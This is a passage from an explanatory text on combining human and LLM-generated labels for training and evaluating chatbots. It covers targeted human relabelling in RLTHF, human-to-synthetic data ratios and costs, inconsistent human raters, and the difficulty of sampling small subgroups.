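Instead of choosing items at random, researchers can ask people to label the ones that a model has probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this for preference data:

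1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If the labelled winner scores much higher than the loser, the label fits the general pattern. If it scores about the same or lower, the label is doubtful.
3. The program reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
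4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, which count several times, and the AI labels that look safest. The process then repeats.

On HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about chatbot answers, accuracy at predicting the human choice rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. At 6%, each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label for a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and 5 times as much on TL;DR.

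The researchers then trained chatbots on the labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained chatbots' answers to the starting model's.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels did better than a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to filtering out noisy labels. But such filtering may also remove the labels of people with unusual but stable preferences.

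Routing can also fail for small groups, because a model may misjudge a group without being uncertain about it. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tested a classifier of medical images that was about 80% accurate overall but missed many positive cases in a minority group. When researchers used the classifier's uncertainty to choose which images humans would label, the estimates were about as precise as those from the human labels alone.

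*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which costs fell by 50% to 96% when people relabelled only the items a model was least confident about. It also cites evidence that people who see a model's label tend to accept it. In a paired sample, this tendency would make the model look more accurate than it is, so the correction would be too small.

Targeted labels can't simply replace the random sample in prediction-powered inference, either. Suppose people rate only the 200 replies that were hardest for the model, and the model's estimate for these is 40 points too high. Subtracting 40 points from the model's overall estimate of 80% would give 40%, far below the true 65%. Researchers need to keep a random sample for the correction, or choose items with known probabilities and weight them accordingly.

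### The ratio of human to synthetic data

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5. The tasks were checking claims against a text and answering questions about a text. On almost all of the eight datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the rest reduced performance sharply. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

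They also estimated how many synthetic examples would help as much as 200 human ones. For the WANLI dataset, the average was about 17,700, so a human example would be worth buying if it cost less than about 88 synthetic ones. The estimates ranged from about 1,200 for one dataset to 282,000 for another. The large estimates are unreliable because extra synthetic data affected accuracy so little that a tiny gain corresponded to a huge number of examples.

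The comparison between human and synthetic data changes when cost is taken into account. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared sources of preference data at equal budgets. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair about helpfulness at one cent, so $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. They trained three small open models on the data.

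Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the improvement stopped or reversed. Human data on helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. It never caught up on summaries. In one case, a small amount of human data made the model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 42% after training on 6,000.

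Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic data worked less well than the best use of either alone. When they spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons. The best results were 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

This seems to contradict Ashok and May's finding, but the tests differed. Ashok and May compared models' answers with human ones, while Banerjee and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which may favour chatbots trained on another model's preferences. In a check of 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the judge is accurate, but two people can't represent the range of human preferences.

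No single ratio is likely to suit every task. Even for one task, counting branches in photographs of canola plants, *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) found that a broad range of ratios worked well. Seven synthetic images per real one worked best, while ratios beyond about 22 gave worse results than real images alone. According to Lambert, leading AI companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

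### When the human answers are unreliable

All these methods treat the human answers as correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot. Removing the least consistent raters from preference data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. For those prompts, a correction based on the original labels would have steered the synthetic data towards different answers than one based on the filtered labels.

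The choice of human annotators also matters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with a group of human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, but crowd workers agreed with those annotators less often. Correcting the models with the crowd workers' labels could have made the models' labels worse.

### Four people out of 200

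A random sample of 200 people will contain, on average, only four members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. It has about a 24% chance of containing two or fewer, and about a 2% chance of containing none.

Four people are too few to estimate a group's opinion well. If 65% of the group likes the chatbot's replies, the standard error of an estimate from four members is 24 points. Suppose instead that only 20% of the group likes the replies, but the figure from the model's ratings is 80%. This 60-point error shifts the population average by only 1.2 points, which is too little to notice when the standard error of that average is 3.4 points. Subtracting the overall correction of 15 points from the group's 80% would give 65%, which is still 45 points too high.

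Researchers would need about 200 members of the group to measure it as precisely as the original sample measured everyone. A random sample would need 10,000 people to include that many, which is also the number of synthetic ratings. It is much cheaper to recruit 200 members deliberately, then reduce their combined weight in the overall average to 2%.

Getting enough human data becomes harder when groups are defined by several traits. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) checked whether groups in clinical data were large enough for a reliable comparison of two models. Of the groups defined by one trait, 75% were large enough, compared with 31.3% of those defined by two traits and none of those defined by three. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that zero cases among three people and zero among 100 give the same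 observed rate. But if the true rate were 63%, about one in 20 samples of three people would contain no cases, while for samples of 100 people to do so equally often, the true rate would have to be about 3%. In the three datasets that paper examined, minorities were more likely to fall into the smallest groups.

There is therefore no universal minimum size for a human sample. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the size needed depends on factors including the subgroup, the variability of the answers and the response rate.

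The sample also has to come from the setting where researchers will use the results. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) warns that a model that matches people on some tasks may not match them on related ones. Likewise, a model that matches some speakers and listeners may not match others. Recordings of Foxy Boston with a familiar interviewer could not correct a simulation of how she talks to strangers.

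In the shopping tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated user matched SAE speakers on average but not AAVE speakers. A correction based only on SAE speakers would have been 0.6 points, leaving the estimate for AAVE speakers 11 points too high. A sample with equal numbers of both would have given a correction of −5 points, which is off by more than 5 points for each group.
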